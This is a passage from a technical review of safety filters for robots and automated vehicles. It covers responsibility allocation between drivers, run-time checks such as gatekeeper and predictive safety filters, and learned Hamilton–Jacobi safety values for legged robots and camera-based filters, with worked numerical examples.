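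*Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (2024) measures responsibility by how far each driver departs from what that driver wanted to do. Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, extend this to situations where responsibility could be divided in more than one way. Each driver has a weight, with a higher weight meaning less responsibility, and the model chooses the safe combination of actions with the smallest weighted sum of squared departures. For example, if two cars with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 must brake by a total of 3 m/s², the first brakes by 0.6 m/s² and the second by 2.4 m/s².

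The training data were five minutes of drone recordings from one busy junction. In one case, a car approaching the junction could at first either speed up or slow down, but as it got closer, the model assigned it more of the responsibility because another car had arrived first. The model's predictions of position one second ahead were wrong by about 0.2 m on average, compared with 0.41 m when assuming that every driver did as they wished and 0.14 m for a network that predicted the drivers' actions directly.

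These results make the learned shares plausible, but nobody can check them directly because the recordings contain no correct shares to compare them with. Most cars in the data were travelling at a steady speed, and two of the five versions of the model learned to give everyone the same share. Each estimate took almost half a second, which is too slow for a supervisor that must act within a tenth of a second. The model also learns how drivers usually behave, which may differ from how they should. If drivers at a junction routinely forced cyclists to brake, a model trained on them would assign the cyclists responsibility for braking.

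### Fault and prevention

Those who would limit the robot's duty argue that a car cannot share a road if it guards against everything other drivers might do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect overly defensive driving to confuse other drivers and block traffic. The frozen robots, the swerve away from a car in its own lane and the 44% figure all support this argument.

The opposing worry is that a car that is never at fault may still be in crashes it could have prevented. Leung and colleagues simulated a car that assumed a neighbouring car would keep its course and speed. The neighbour curved into its lane and they collided. In the same situation, a car that guarded against every move the neighbour could make avoided the collision.

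The two sides agree more about what to do once someone has made a mistake. In the example of the 29 m gap, the rear car hits the front car if it brakes at the minimum of 5 m/s², but stops more than 11 m short if it brakes at 8 m/s² after the same delay. The fifth rule of RSS requires the harder braking, because a car must avoid a collision if it safely can, even when another driver is at fault, as the front driver is here.

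Researchers still disagree about how much freedom a robot should give up before anyone has made a mistake. A larger gap protects the robot if the vehicle ahead brakes harder, but it restricts the robot on every journey. The present evidence is unlikely to settle the question, because these comparisons used simulations, recordings and controlled tests, and none counted crashes in public traffic.

 

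Someone also has to choose the limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the figures in their formulas. These figures determine blame as well as spacing. If b_max were 10 m/s² instead of 8, the front driver who braked at 10 would have done nothing wrong, and the car 29 m behind would have been 5 m too close. In 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions in safety models for automated driving. Cosner and colleagues cite it as a source of basic safe driving behaviour. Pek and Althoff take their limits from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty.

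Limits of this kind only partly answer the 2018 objection that an agent is penalized for what others do. The robot is not responsible for behaviour that the designer ruled out, but it still gives up speed or space for everything that others are allowed to do. For example, a person is allowed to push a cart through a side door, so a robot in the corridor must slow down for the door, and it could still go faster by blocking the door.

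## 2018–2026: Checking the conservative policy before every action

Even when a robot can assume limits on other people's behaviour, it still has to work out whether it could reach safety whatever they do within those limits. Leung and colleagues spent about 70 hours computing a table of safety values for their car. A robot that sees new obstacles every few seconds doesn't have time to compute such a table, but it can simulate its conservative policy before each action. In 2004, Schouwenaars and colleagues' flight planner did this once a second. *gatekeeper* (Agrawal, Chen and Panagou, 2022) describes a small quadrotor that ran a similar check 20 times a second on its onboard computer.

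### One check, step by step

Suppose the robot driving at a wall is 15 m from the line, moving at 10 m/s, and damp patches may reduce its braking from 5 to 4 m/s². Its controller issues a command ten times a second.

1. The controller proposes an action, here accelerating at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second.
2. The filter predicts the result. The robot would be 13.99 m from the line and moving at 10.2 m/s.
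3. From there, the filter simulates the conservative policy under the worst disturbance. With only 4 m/s² of braking, the robot would need 13.0 m to stop.
4. The robot would stop about 1 m short of the line, inside the safe region, so the filter accepts the action. It also stores the whole plan, which is to accelerate for a tenth of a second and then brake until stopped.
5. A tenth of a second later, the controller proposes the same action again. The robot would now end up 12.96 m from the line and need 13.52 m. The filter rejects the action, and the robot carries out the rest of the stored plan by braking.

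The simulation covers less than three seconds, but the earlier proof shows that the stored plan is safe forever. The robot also needs a plan that passes the check before it first moves. If it starts at rest in a clear spot, staying there is such a plan.

The worst disturbance is obvious for braking, but wind can push a machine in any direction. To allow for this, the filter can simulate one path and require a clear margin around it. Agrawal and colleagues found that this can trap a robot. If a plan needs 10 cm of clearance and ends exactly 10 cm from an obstacle, wind may push the robot 4 cm closer. Every new plan then starts with too little clearance, so the filter rejects them all and the robot stays where it is. For their quadrotor, the researchers therefore required 10 cm of clearance along the path, which is enough for safety, and 20 cm at its end so that the robot can leave again.

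### What the designs have in common

Hsu and colleagues argue in their review that seemingly different safety filters share one modular structure, and that a single theorem covers every provably correct one. *Safety with Agency* (2025) lists the kinds of filter the review brings together: Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, control barrier functions, model predictive control and Lyapunov methods. A table of safety values and a run-time simulation both test whether the next state belongs to a set that some policy can keep the system inside. Most of the computing for the table is done before the robot moves, while the simulation has to be run at every check.

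The run-time designs differ in what the designer fixes and what the computer chooses.

| Design | Fixed in advance | Chosen at each check |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration with a safe terminal set | A safe region and a policy that can hold it | A sequence of actions that ends in the region |
| Predictive safety filter | A safe region and a policy that can hold it | A sequence that ends in the region and begins as close as possible to the proposed action |
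| Backup control barrier function | A safe region and a policy that leads to it | The allowed action closest to the proposed one |
| Model predictive shielding | A safe region, a policy that leads to it, and a switch to that policy after one step | Whether to accept the proposed action |
| gatekeeper | A safe region and a policy that leads to it | How long to follow the proposed plan before switching |

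### Searching for a way back

Model predictive control plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first and then plans again. A safe terminal set is a safe region in which every plan must end. According to Cao and Coogan's *Safe Learning-based Predictive Control from Efficient Reachability* (2023), Koller and colleagues used this idea in 2018 for an agent when the effects of its actions are not fully known. The agent may explore as long as, with high probability, a path back to safety exists at every step.

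Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive safety filter adds the same kind of search to any controller. It looks for a plan that avoids failure, ends in the terminal set and starts with an action u as close as possible to the proposed action, usually by minimising the squared difference between the two. The search can find manoeuvres that nobody programmed. For example, if the robot is 8 m from a post at 10 m/s, it could find the swerve that a check of braking alone would miss. However, the search can be slow, and Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, caution that it can also fail without warning. The robot then has to rely on its last stored plan.

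Cao and Coogan start from the same problem as Koller and colleagues. Their system must reach a goal outside its safe region while it learns an unknown disturbance, such as ice or wind, with a Gaussian process. At each step, the program tries up to three things:

1. It looks for a plan that reaches the goal safely despite the remaining uncertainty. If it finds one, the system carries out the whole plan.
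2. Otherwise it looks for a plan that explores and then returns to the safe region. The system carries out the first action and the program starts again.
3. If it finds neither, the system continues with the last stored plan and then follows the safety controller.

To predict where the system could go, the program tracks two opposite corners of a box that contains all the possible states. For example, if a robot moving at 10 m/s brakes at between 4 and 5 m/s² for one second, it travels between 7.5 and 8 m and slows to between 5 and 6 m/s. The program finds these limits by simulating only the weakest and strongest braking. The box shrinks as the system learns more about the disturbance. Hsu and colleagues caution that a robot can fail between two time steps even if it is safe at both, so it matters that Cao and Coogan also check six or seven boxes in between.

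In simulation, a car (four state variables) crossed an icy road and a flying machine (six state variables) climbed through wind. Both explored first and reached their goals once they had enough data. But each action took about 18 minutes to compute on average for the car and nine for the flying machine. The car was supposed to act every 0.05 seconds, so the program was more than 20,000 times too slow. About 60% of the car's computing time went on the Gaussian process, and that work could be split across several processors. Even if it took no time, each action would still take about seven minutes.

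Selim, Alanwar and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis*, use recorded data to predict the motion of a robot whose equations are unknown. Their program adjusts an unsafe plan until the predicted states avoid every obstacle and the plan ends in braking. If the program can't do this, the robot runs a fail-safe manoeuvre. The learning agent is also penalised for choosing an unsafe action. The obstacles in their work do not move, but the 2018 objection could apply again among people. If someone stepped in front of the robot and left it with no safe plan, the agent could be penalised whatever it proposed.

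### Correcting an action instead of rejecting it

Backup control barrier functions, which Ames, Gurriet, Chen and colleagues developed, avoid abrupt switching by correcting the action gradually. Let h be the smallest margin along the simulated conservative manoeuvre, counting also how far inside the safe region it ends. This is a safety value under one named policy. In its most common form, the filter requires every action to satisfy

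dh/dt + γ·h ≥ 0,

where the designer chooses the positive number γ. The margin may fall at a rate of at most γ·h, so it can fall quickly when it is large and must stop falling when it reaches zero. Among the actions that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to the controller's proposal.

For the robot on a dry floor, h = d − v²/10, and the inequality limits its acceleration a to

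a ≤ 5·(γ·h/v − 1).

With γ = 5, a robot moving at 10 m/s may keep its speed but not increase it when it is 12 m from the line. At the same speed, it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more at 11 m, and fully at 10 m. A larger γ lets the robot brake later and harder.

The filter applies a separate inequality at many moments along the manoeuvre, and for each one it calculates how the current action would shift the rest of the path. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, this took 10 to 28 milliseconds per check, compared with 1 to 3 for model predictive shielding. Tonkens and Herbert (2022), in *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, consider the filter typically unsuitable for hardware. They instead start a grid computation from the set that the conservative policy certifies. Each pass produces a set at least as safe as the one before, so a robot can use the result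 before the computation finishes. Like other grid methods, this works for up to about six state variables. In a thesis, Gurriet compares ways of trading caution against computing time, using a Segway, a factory arm, a quadrotor and a walking exoskeleton as examples.

### When to switch

Bastani and Li's model predictive shielding tests only the plan of taking the proposed action for one step and then following the conservative policy, while gatekeeper tests many plans. It might follow the controller's plan for ten seconds before switching to the conservative policy, then nine, then eight, and it accepts the longest version that stays safe. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts every state that shielding accepts, because the one-step plan is among those it can test. It can also accept states that shielding rejects. For example, a lane change that would hit a neighbouring car now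 may be clear in five seconds, once the robot has overtaken that car.

Kim and colleagues tested this in two simulations. In the first, a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s had to reach the far end of a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly came through at 3 m/s. The conservative policy was to move into a pocket in the side wall. In the second, a car drove along an empty lane, and its conservative policy was to move to another empty lane by crossing a lane with a moving vehicle in it. The percentages show how much of the time the filter did not override the controller.

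| Filter | Hallway | Reached the end of the hallway? | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

With the barrier function or shielding, the robot returned to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, so it stayed safe but never finished the task. With gatekeeper, the robot hid there once and then left for the goal. On the highway, the other filters made the car change lanes although its own lane was clear.

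These are averages over only five trials, and one of gatekeeper's developers is also an author of the comparison. The advantage depends on long forecasts. In the hallway, gatekeeper searched for switching times up to 10 seconds ahead and simulated another 12 seconds of the conservative policy, so it required a forecast of the obstacle's position up to 22 seconds ahead. Such a forecast is easy for an obstacle that always moves at 3 m/s, but much harder for a person. With a short search or widely spaced switching times, gatekeeper behaves almost like shielding.

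Agrawal and Panagou also work out how much performance gatekeeper can lose. The robot follows the proposed plan until it switches to the conservative policy, so it can lose performance only after the switch. If it loses 1 point for each second away from a ten-second plan and follows the plan for seven seconds, it scores at most 3 points below the best safe plan. For a formation of aircraft avoiding obstacles and weapons, they found close-to-optimal plans in about 1% of the time that a general-purpose optimiser needed. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025) applies the method to formations of aircraft over cities.

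### A wildfire and a field of obstacles

Agrawal and colleagues simulated a helicopter tracing the edge of a wildfire. Its conservative policy was to fly straight away from the fire, faster than the fire could spread, because the fire could reach a hovering helicopter. The safe region moved outwards with the fire. The helicopter was supposed to fly at 15 m/s, 100 m from the edge. The only information available to it was its camera's view out to 1 km and an upper limit of 8 km/h on the fire's spread.

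| Method | Closest distance to the fire | Average distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner without a filter | 32 m inside it | 98 m | 15.1 m/s |
| Planner that kept to known safe space for a limited time | 40 m | 101 m | 12.6 m/s |
| Filter that blends in the conservative policy | 81 m | 240 m | 10.1 m/s |
| gatekeeper | 49 m | 108 m | 14.9 m/s |

The planner with the limited horizon kept the helicopter out of the fire but flew it into a pocket, where the fire surrounded it. gatekeeper avoided the pocket because it could not certify a way out. The blending filter kept pushing the helicopter away from the fire, at right angles to its intended direction. Doubling the assumed spreading speed to 16 km/h raised gatekeeper's average distance from the fire to 148 m and cut its speed to 12.1 m/s, although the real fire was no faster.

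They also compared gatekeeper with a predictive filter in 15 simulated corridors full of cylinders. The quadrotor never crashed with either filter, and it reached the goal in 13 corridors with gatekeeper and 10 with the predictive filter. Gatekeeper's checks took about 3 milliseconds, while the predictive filter's took 14 to 57. However, the quadrotor flew more slowly with gatekeeper in all five of the easiest corridors, including one where it flew at 0.35 m/s instead of 0.90.

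In a real flight, the quadrotor's planner first planned a path through a gap 45 cm wide. The quadrotor was 30 cm across but needed 58 cm with its safety margins, so gatekeeper rejected the plan, and the quadrotor stopped and turned to look around. The program then marked the route as blocked so that the planner would try another. This happened nine times before the quadrotor found a route that passed the check and reached its goal without a collision.

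A quadrotor can't hover safely forever because its battery eventually runs out, which Agrawal and colleagues left out of their model. *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (Cherenson, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) adds limits on resources. Its program also generates many possible fallback paths and looks for one that uses little of the resource, instead of relying on a hand-designed fallback.

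### When something changes between two checks

A stored plan's safety depends on the forecast behind it. Agrawal and colleagues require that any place the filter predicts will be free at a certain time is really free then, and that later sensor data never reverse the prediction. The fire forecasts met this condition because every plan allowed for the fire's edge to advance by up to 22 m, the most it could move in the ten seconds between camera images.

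Suppose the braking robot's model contains no moving objects, and someone pushes a cart into its path just after a check, as in the corridor example. If the robot can no longer stop in time, every new plan fails the next check and the robot follows its stored plan, which is to brake. Braking at least reduces the speed of the crash. A stored plan to swerve could be worse, because it might steer the robot towards a person who had just stepped out.

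Hsu and colleagues use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions under which a guarantee applies, including how nearby agents behave. In this example, the cart is outside that domain.

In the quadrotor tests, gatekeeper treated all unseen space as occupied. Stored plans never entered that space, so a newly discovered cylinder could never block a stored plan. The predictive filter used the same map and had the same protection. *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2019) also covers spaces that a robot has not seen before, using Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. It assumes a static environment and sensors that work perfectly within their range.

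Selim and colleagues assume that the robot senses every obstacle instantly. For sensors with a limited range, they suggest using the robot's top speed and braking distance to calculate how far ahead it must detect an obstacle. Cao and Coogan's program receives the unsafe regions in advance, so a new region that lay across its stored plans would invalidate them. Their system also stops checking once it starts a plan that reaches the goal, which in the flying example can take up to a second.

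Kim and colleagues' formulations of model predictive shielding and backup barrier functions start from a given definition of failure. The filter can add a new obstacle at the next check, but the proof still holds only if the conservative policy works from the robot's current state. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* extends barrier functions to account for moving surroundings and the robot's response delay.

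Another approach separates the forecast from the response. *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019) takes predictions of other agents' motion as given and guarantees that the robot responds to them correctly. The guarantee does not apply if a prediction is wrong. The method computes the possible results of each of the robot's manoeuvres beforehand, including its fail-safe ending.

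Allowing for every possible movement would bring back the freezing problem. In the quadrotor tests, the filter used a block of mapped space that reached 2 m from the craft on each side. If people just outside the block might walk in at 1.5 m/s, none of it would be certain to stay free for more than 1.3 seconds, but the filter had to check up to four seconds ahead. Agrawal and colleagues expect the known free space to vanish if a robot has to allow for anything moving. They suggest maps that label objects, so that the robot would allow for movement by people but not by walls.

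## 2019–2026: Learned safe sets for systems too large to compute

The run-time checks need a conservative policy designed in advance. A wheeled robot can brake, but a four-legged robot that stops in mid-stride may fall over. Engineers can't compute its best policy on a grid either, because one model of such a robot has 36 state variables, and 30 grid points per variable would make about 10⁵³ points in total. Since 2019, researchers have trained neural networks to estimate V for such machines and learn a conservative policy at the same time. The networks can handle far larger systems than grids can, but their estimates may be wrong.

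### Learning V one step at a time

If a system moves in steps and has no disturbance, its safety value satisfies

V(s) = min[g(s), max over a of V(s′)],

where g(s) is the present margin and s′ is the state that action a leads to. The best margin that the robot can guarantee is therefore the smaller of its margin now and the best value it can get after one step.

A program could apply this rule repeatedly until V stopped changing, but it might never correct a wrong first guess. Suppose a robot stands on a flat floor at the top of an icy ramp that leads down to a pool. It can stay on the floor or step onto the ramp, where it slides down one square per time step. The true V on the floor is 3, because the robot can stay there with a margin of 3 m. If the program starts with a guess of −1 for every state, both staying and stepping onto the ramp appear to lead to −1. The update then gives −1 again,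 however often the program repeats it.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this problem with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Their discounted safety Bellman equation is

V(s) = (1 − γ)·g(s) + γ·min[g(s), max over a of V(s′)].

*λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. The episode ends immediately with probability 1 − γ, in which case only the current margin counts. With γ = 0.9, the wrong guess of −1 for the floor becomes −0.6, then −0.24, then 0.08, and keeps rising towards 3. Each update reduces the largest error by at least a tenth, so the values converge to the same answer from any initial guess.

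If the program starts from the present margins instead, it needs only two updates:

| | Floor | Upper ramp | Lower ramp | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present margin, used as the first guess | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| After one update | 3 | 1.1 | −0.8 | −1 |
| After two updates | 3 | −0.52 | −0.8 | −1 |

The first update gives the lower ramp a value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, because the next square is the pool. The upper ramp's value is still positive, because the program used the old value of the lower ramp. The second update gives the upper ramp 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.52, and a third update changes nothing.

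For a large system, a neural network stores either V or the value of each action in each state. The program uses recorded steps to adjust the network's output towards the right-hand side of the equation, so it doesn't need the equations of motion. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues compared their results with exact and numerical solutions, then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

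Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, whereas this equation uses only the worst moment. Suppose one route has margins of 5, 5, −1 and 5 m, so the robot hits something once, and another has a margin of 1 m at all four steps. The totals are 14 and 4, so an agent that maximized the total would choose the route with the crash. The lowest margins are −1 and 1, so an agent that maximized the lowest margin would choose the safe route. A designer could instead subtract a crash penalty from the total, but would then have to work out how large to make it.

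### What the discount does to the safe set

With γ = 0.6, the lower ramp gets −0.2 and the upper ramp gets 0.68, so the program labels the upper ramp safe, although a robot there cannot avoid the pool. The same mistake occurs with γ = 0.9 on a longer ramp. On a ramp of four squares with margins of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the top square gets about 0.25. Raising γ towards 1 removes the mistake, but errors in the guesses then shrink more slowly.

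In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) point out that the discounted safety value is not necessarily conservative. Their version is, because it also requires the robot to reach a target. An episode that ends before the robot arrives counts as a failure, so discounting can only shrink the set of successful states. If the floor is the target and every other square has a target margin of −1, both ramp squares get a value of −1 for any γ.

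*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores a fixed policy by βᵏ, where β is a discount factor and k is the number of steps the policy takes to reach a known safe set without a failure. With β = 0.9, arriving after three steps scores 0.73, and never arriving scores 0. In a deterministic system, the score is positive exactly when the policy succeeds, so discounting does not change which states the policy certifies. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) offers another update that keeps the safe region's boundary correct, and its numerical results closely match conventional solutions.

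These results apply to exact solutions, which a neural network only approximates. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues therefore use a supervisor that simulates the learned policy before each action, as in the run-time checks. This restores the guarantee as long as the simulation is accurate.

Researchers also began to use the safety value while training the task policy. Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning (Yu and colleagues, 2022) looks for the highest reward among policies that stay in the learned safe set. According to *Feasible Reachable Policy Iteration* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2024), this restriction avoids the violent swings of methods that keep adjusting a penalty weight. RESPO (2023) extended the approach to stochastic systems and trained agents outside the safe set to return to it with as little violation as possible.

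### Training a network on the equation itself

*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) keeps the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation but replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns V. The training program picks random states and times, measures how far the network is from satisfying the equation there, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. It also compares V with the present margin at the final moment, where the correct answer is known. Without this comparison, the network could satisfy the equation with a useless answer, such as the same value everywhere. Training starts at the final moment and gradually moves to earlier times.

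The equation contains the slopes of V, so the network has to get the slopes right too. Many networks build their output from straight pieces, and the slope jumps wherever two pieces meet. Bansal and Tomlin used sine waves instead of straight pieces. On the two-vehicle pursuit game, their network misclassified 0.43% of the volume. Networks with three more common designs had errors about ten times as large, measured against the known solution.

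| Problem | State variables | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, relative positions | 3 | 16 hours |
| The same two vehicles, separate positions | 6 | 17 hours |
| One pursuer and two evaders | 9 | 20 hours |
| Two cars passing a stranded car | 10 | 25 hours |

Going from three variables to six added only an hour and hardly changed the accuracy. The nine-variable solution also showed a danger that analyzing each pair of vehicles separately had missed. From some positions, the pursuer can force the two evaders to collide with each other, although each could escape if it faced the pursuer alone.

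Bansal and Tomlin don't expect the method to work for every large system. They suspect that V has a simple underlying structure for many common robots, which would explain the short training times. They also say that the network will inevitably make errors, which makes a theoretical guarantee difficult.

### Bounding the errors afterwards

An engineer can still test a finished network. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, do this in four steps:

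1. Take all the states where the learned V is above a chosen level.
2. Draw N of these states at random and simulate the learned controller from each one.
3. Count the number k of simulations that end in failure.
4. Find a fraction ε for which a set with that share of unsafe states would produce k or fewer failures with probability at most β.

With confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the set is then unsafe. With no failures, the condition in step 4 becomes (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β. For β = 10⁻¹⁶, about 36,800 simulations without a failure show that at most 0.1% of the set is unsafe. Five failures in the same number of simulations would raise the limit to about 0.14%.

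An earlier method could certify only sets in which no simulation had failed, so a few errors by the network could rule out a large region. In a three-vehicle problem, Lin and Bansal lowered the required level of safety from 99.999% to 99.974%, which enlarged the certified volume from 0.56 to 0.81.

That trade-off is good for many purposes, but the percentage is an average over randomly chosen states. The unsafe states may be close together, and a robot whose task kept taking it into that region would fail much more often than the average failure rate. The simulation also has to match the real machine.

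*Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty* (Liu, Cho and Choi, 2026) covers models that have the right form but contain unknown parameters, such as an engine's thrust. The method estimates a range for these parameters from a few short recordings, then calculates a lower bound on the Hamiltonian H that holds in every state with a chosen probability, 90% in the tests. In a two-variable system, the resulting safe sets lay inside the true one, while sets based only on the best estimates included unsafe states.

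For a lunar lander with six variables, they used DeepReach, which their theorem does not cover, and checked the result by random simulation. Their program's initial estimates for the lander's engines were centred on the correct values, which probably made the test easier.

### Legged robots trained against an opponent

Adding a disturbance b to the safety equation turns learning into a game, with V(s′) replaced by its minimum over b. In *ISAACS*, Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac train two policies against each other, one to keep the system safe and the other to make it fail. A leaderboard ranks the policies by how well they do against one another. The learned safety controller then serves as the conservative policy. In tests with a car, the filter simulates one step of the proposed action followed by this policy. It computes how far disturbances could push the car off the simulated path and checks that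 whole region for collisions.

*Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) brought the approach to walking robots. Earlier filters for these robots relied on simplified models and could fail when something knocked the robot out of its usual gait. Before each action, the new filter simulates a game between the learned conservative policy and the learned opponent, and blocks the action if the robot would lose. A push that the opponent never learned to make could still knock the robot over.

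*MAGICS* (2024) improved the training and compared the result with *ISAACS* on a real Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. People tugged at the robot while a filter acted to keep it from falling. With the *MAGICS* policy, the robot stayed up for the full 25 seconds against forces that peaked above 120 newtons, roughly the weight of 12 kg, and was more robust than with the *ISAACS* policy. The training provably converges, but only to a local solution, in which neither the policy nor the simulated adversary it trains against can improve through a small change, so a very different kind of push might still make the robot fall.

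In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), Oh, Nguyen and colleagues had the same type of robot jump across a 25 cm gap, land, and stay upright, a task in which staying still is safe but useless. They trained two safety values in turn. The first measures how well the robot can stay safe on the far side for ever. The second measures how safely it can reach a state from which it can do so. The learned conservative policy therefore has one part for getting across and another for staying safe afterwards.

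They compared this filter with two simpler ones in 1,000 simulated attempts each. All three supervised the same walking controller while a learned opponent pushed the robot's body with up to 30 newtons.

| What the filter was trained to do | Avoided failure | Reached the far side | Crossed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid failure | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Reach the far side without failing first | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
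| Reach the far side and stay safe there | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

With the second filter, the robot often crossed the gap but fell on landing, because the filter's training did not account for anything after arrival. The third filter also worked on the real robot, which jumped the gap and landed safely.

Oh and colleagues prove that, with exact safety values, their filter keeps the robot safe against every allowed push from almost every state where that is possible. The learned filter failed in 13.1% of the simulated attempts. They note that the proof does not automatically extend to learned values, and suggest statistical tests like those of Lin and Bansal.

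A filter must also work once a fall is unavoidable. *FAITH* (2026) trains one filter that keeps the robot safe while that is still possible, and after that chooses actions that reduce whatever measure of harm the designer supplies.

Conditions can also change after training. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, therefore add road friction, the shape of the track edges and disturbance strength to their network's inputs. For the braking robot, such a network could return a V of 2 at 12 m and 10 m/s on a dry floor, and −0.5 at the same distance and speed on a damp one, without retraining, but it would need the correct friction value for each floor. The team tested the filter on a full-size car near the limit of its grip. Lap times varied by only 3.1% across three versions of the safety value, so the added flexibility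 did little to slow the car.

### Failures that only a camera can see

Engineers can write the margin for a fall as a formula involving height and tilt, but a formula for spilled sweets is much harder. A latent safety filter learns the margin from pictures. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes the usual method:

1. A world model learns to compress camera images into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and to predict how each action will change it.
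2. People label recorded observations as failures or not, and a classifier learns a margin g from the labels.
3. The program learns V and a conservative policy from the discounted safety equation, using futures that the world model predicts.
4. During use, the filter applies the usual switching rule, with a threshold for V that the designer chooses.

The robot can therefore learn to avoid spills without causing more of them during step 3. In one set of tests, the tasks were to steer around an obstacle, to move objects in simulated clutter without toppling any, and to use a real arm to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. In the clutter task, the arm was allowed to touch, push and tilt the objects. A simple rule against contact would have made that task impossible.

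*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) aims to let people describe the failure to avoid in words, so they wouldn't need a new filter for every kind of accident.

A latent filter can't respond to anything that the compression has thrown away. Suppose the latent state is the same for an open bag and a sealed one. The filter then has to treat both as fragile, which slows the robot down, or both as sealed, which leads to spills. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) measures how much unnecessary caution such overlaps force on a filter. It compares three designs:

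- The designer trains a classifier or a similar component on top of a finished world model.
- The designer includes the safety labels when training the world model, so that the latent state also has to predict safety.
- The designer trains a separate encoder on the safety labels and places it beside the world model.

In the first design, the labels cannot recover a detail that the world model has already lost. The other two designs can preserve such details, but only for failures that someone has labelled.

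### Situations unlike the training data

A network's estimate of V may be badly wrong in states unlike those it was trained on. *Shield-Loco* (2026) finds that learned filters for legged robots are very safe in familiar conditions but vulnerable outside them. Gathering more experience only partly solves this problem. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, warns that learning V takes many samples and that networks can forget what they learned earlier as they continue training.

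The filter itself causes some of the mismatch. If the training data contain only the task policy's actions, they lack the mixture of task actions and corrections that occurs in use. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) trains a filter for a robot hand on data collected with the filter running, so the data include this mixture.

Another approach is to measure the model's uncertainty. *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Wang, Borquez and Bansal, 2024) trains several networks to predict a machine's motion and uses their disagreement as the disturbance bound. Suppose three networks predict that full braking will slow a robot by 4.8, 5.0 and 5.2 m/s². Their standard deviation is about 0.16, so a bound of two standard deviations would reduce the assumed braking from the average of 5.0 to 4.67 m/s². At 10 m/s, the robot would then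 allow 10.7 m to stop instead of 10 m.

In tests on a simulated pendulum and a small wheeled robot, the method was safer without being overly restrictive. But if none of the networks had been trained on data from oily floors, they could all predict 5 m/s² and be wrong, and the guarantee would fail.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* lists a 2025 paper on latent filters that account for uncertainty to avoid failures in unfamiliar situations. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) combines a latent filter with a statistical technique that adjusts to observed prediction errors. Because such a technique can adjust only after errors occur, it is better suited to gradual changes than to sudden ones.

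### What these methods record about causes

The margins in these studies depend on what happened, not on who or what caused it. Oh and colleagues calculate the margin from the jumping robot's height above the ground, its tilt and any contact other than with its feet. A fall therefore counts the same whether the robot misjudged its step or something pushed it. Image labels work the same way, because a picture of spilled sweets doesn't show whether the arm tipped the bag or a visitor knocked it.

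The methods differ more in how they treat other agents. In the simulated races that Oh and colleagues also ran, a rival car followed a fixed control program and the model contained no disturbance, so the filter learned how that particular rival drove. It avoided collisions in 98.0% of 1,000 races, but this is weak evidence of how it would perform against a rival who drives differently. The latent method above has no adversarial disturbance either, so its world model can only learn other people's behaviour as part of how the scene normally changes.

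*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) instead considers a game between two robots and trains each robot's conservative policy against an opponent that tries to make it fail, whatever the real opponent's goal. This is the same worst-case game as in 2005, but with a neural network instead of a grid.

*LEAP-CBF* (2026) shows how a safety filter can fail when the other agent departs from the model. A four-legged robot had to walk through four waypoints while avoiding a small drone. In training, the drone flew straight at constant speed, but in the real test it randomly turned towards the robot. A Hamilton–Jacobi filter let the robot collide with the drone after one such turn, while the new filter avoided the collision. The second-best filter overall was based on the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, which includes an opponent. The test treats the drone's turns as a disturbance but still counts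 a collision as the robot's failure.

Research on small problems with a finite list of states offers a clearer way to separate causes. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) defines a fault as an action that can take the system from a safe state to an unsafe one. A state is safe only if some policy avoids failure whatever happens, so the agent could have avoided every fault.

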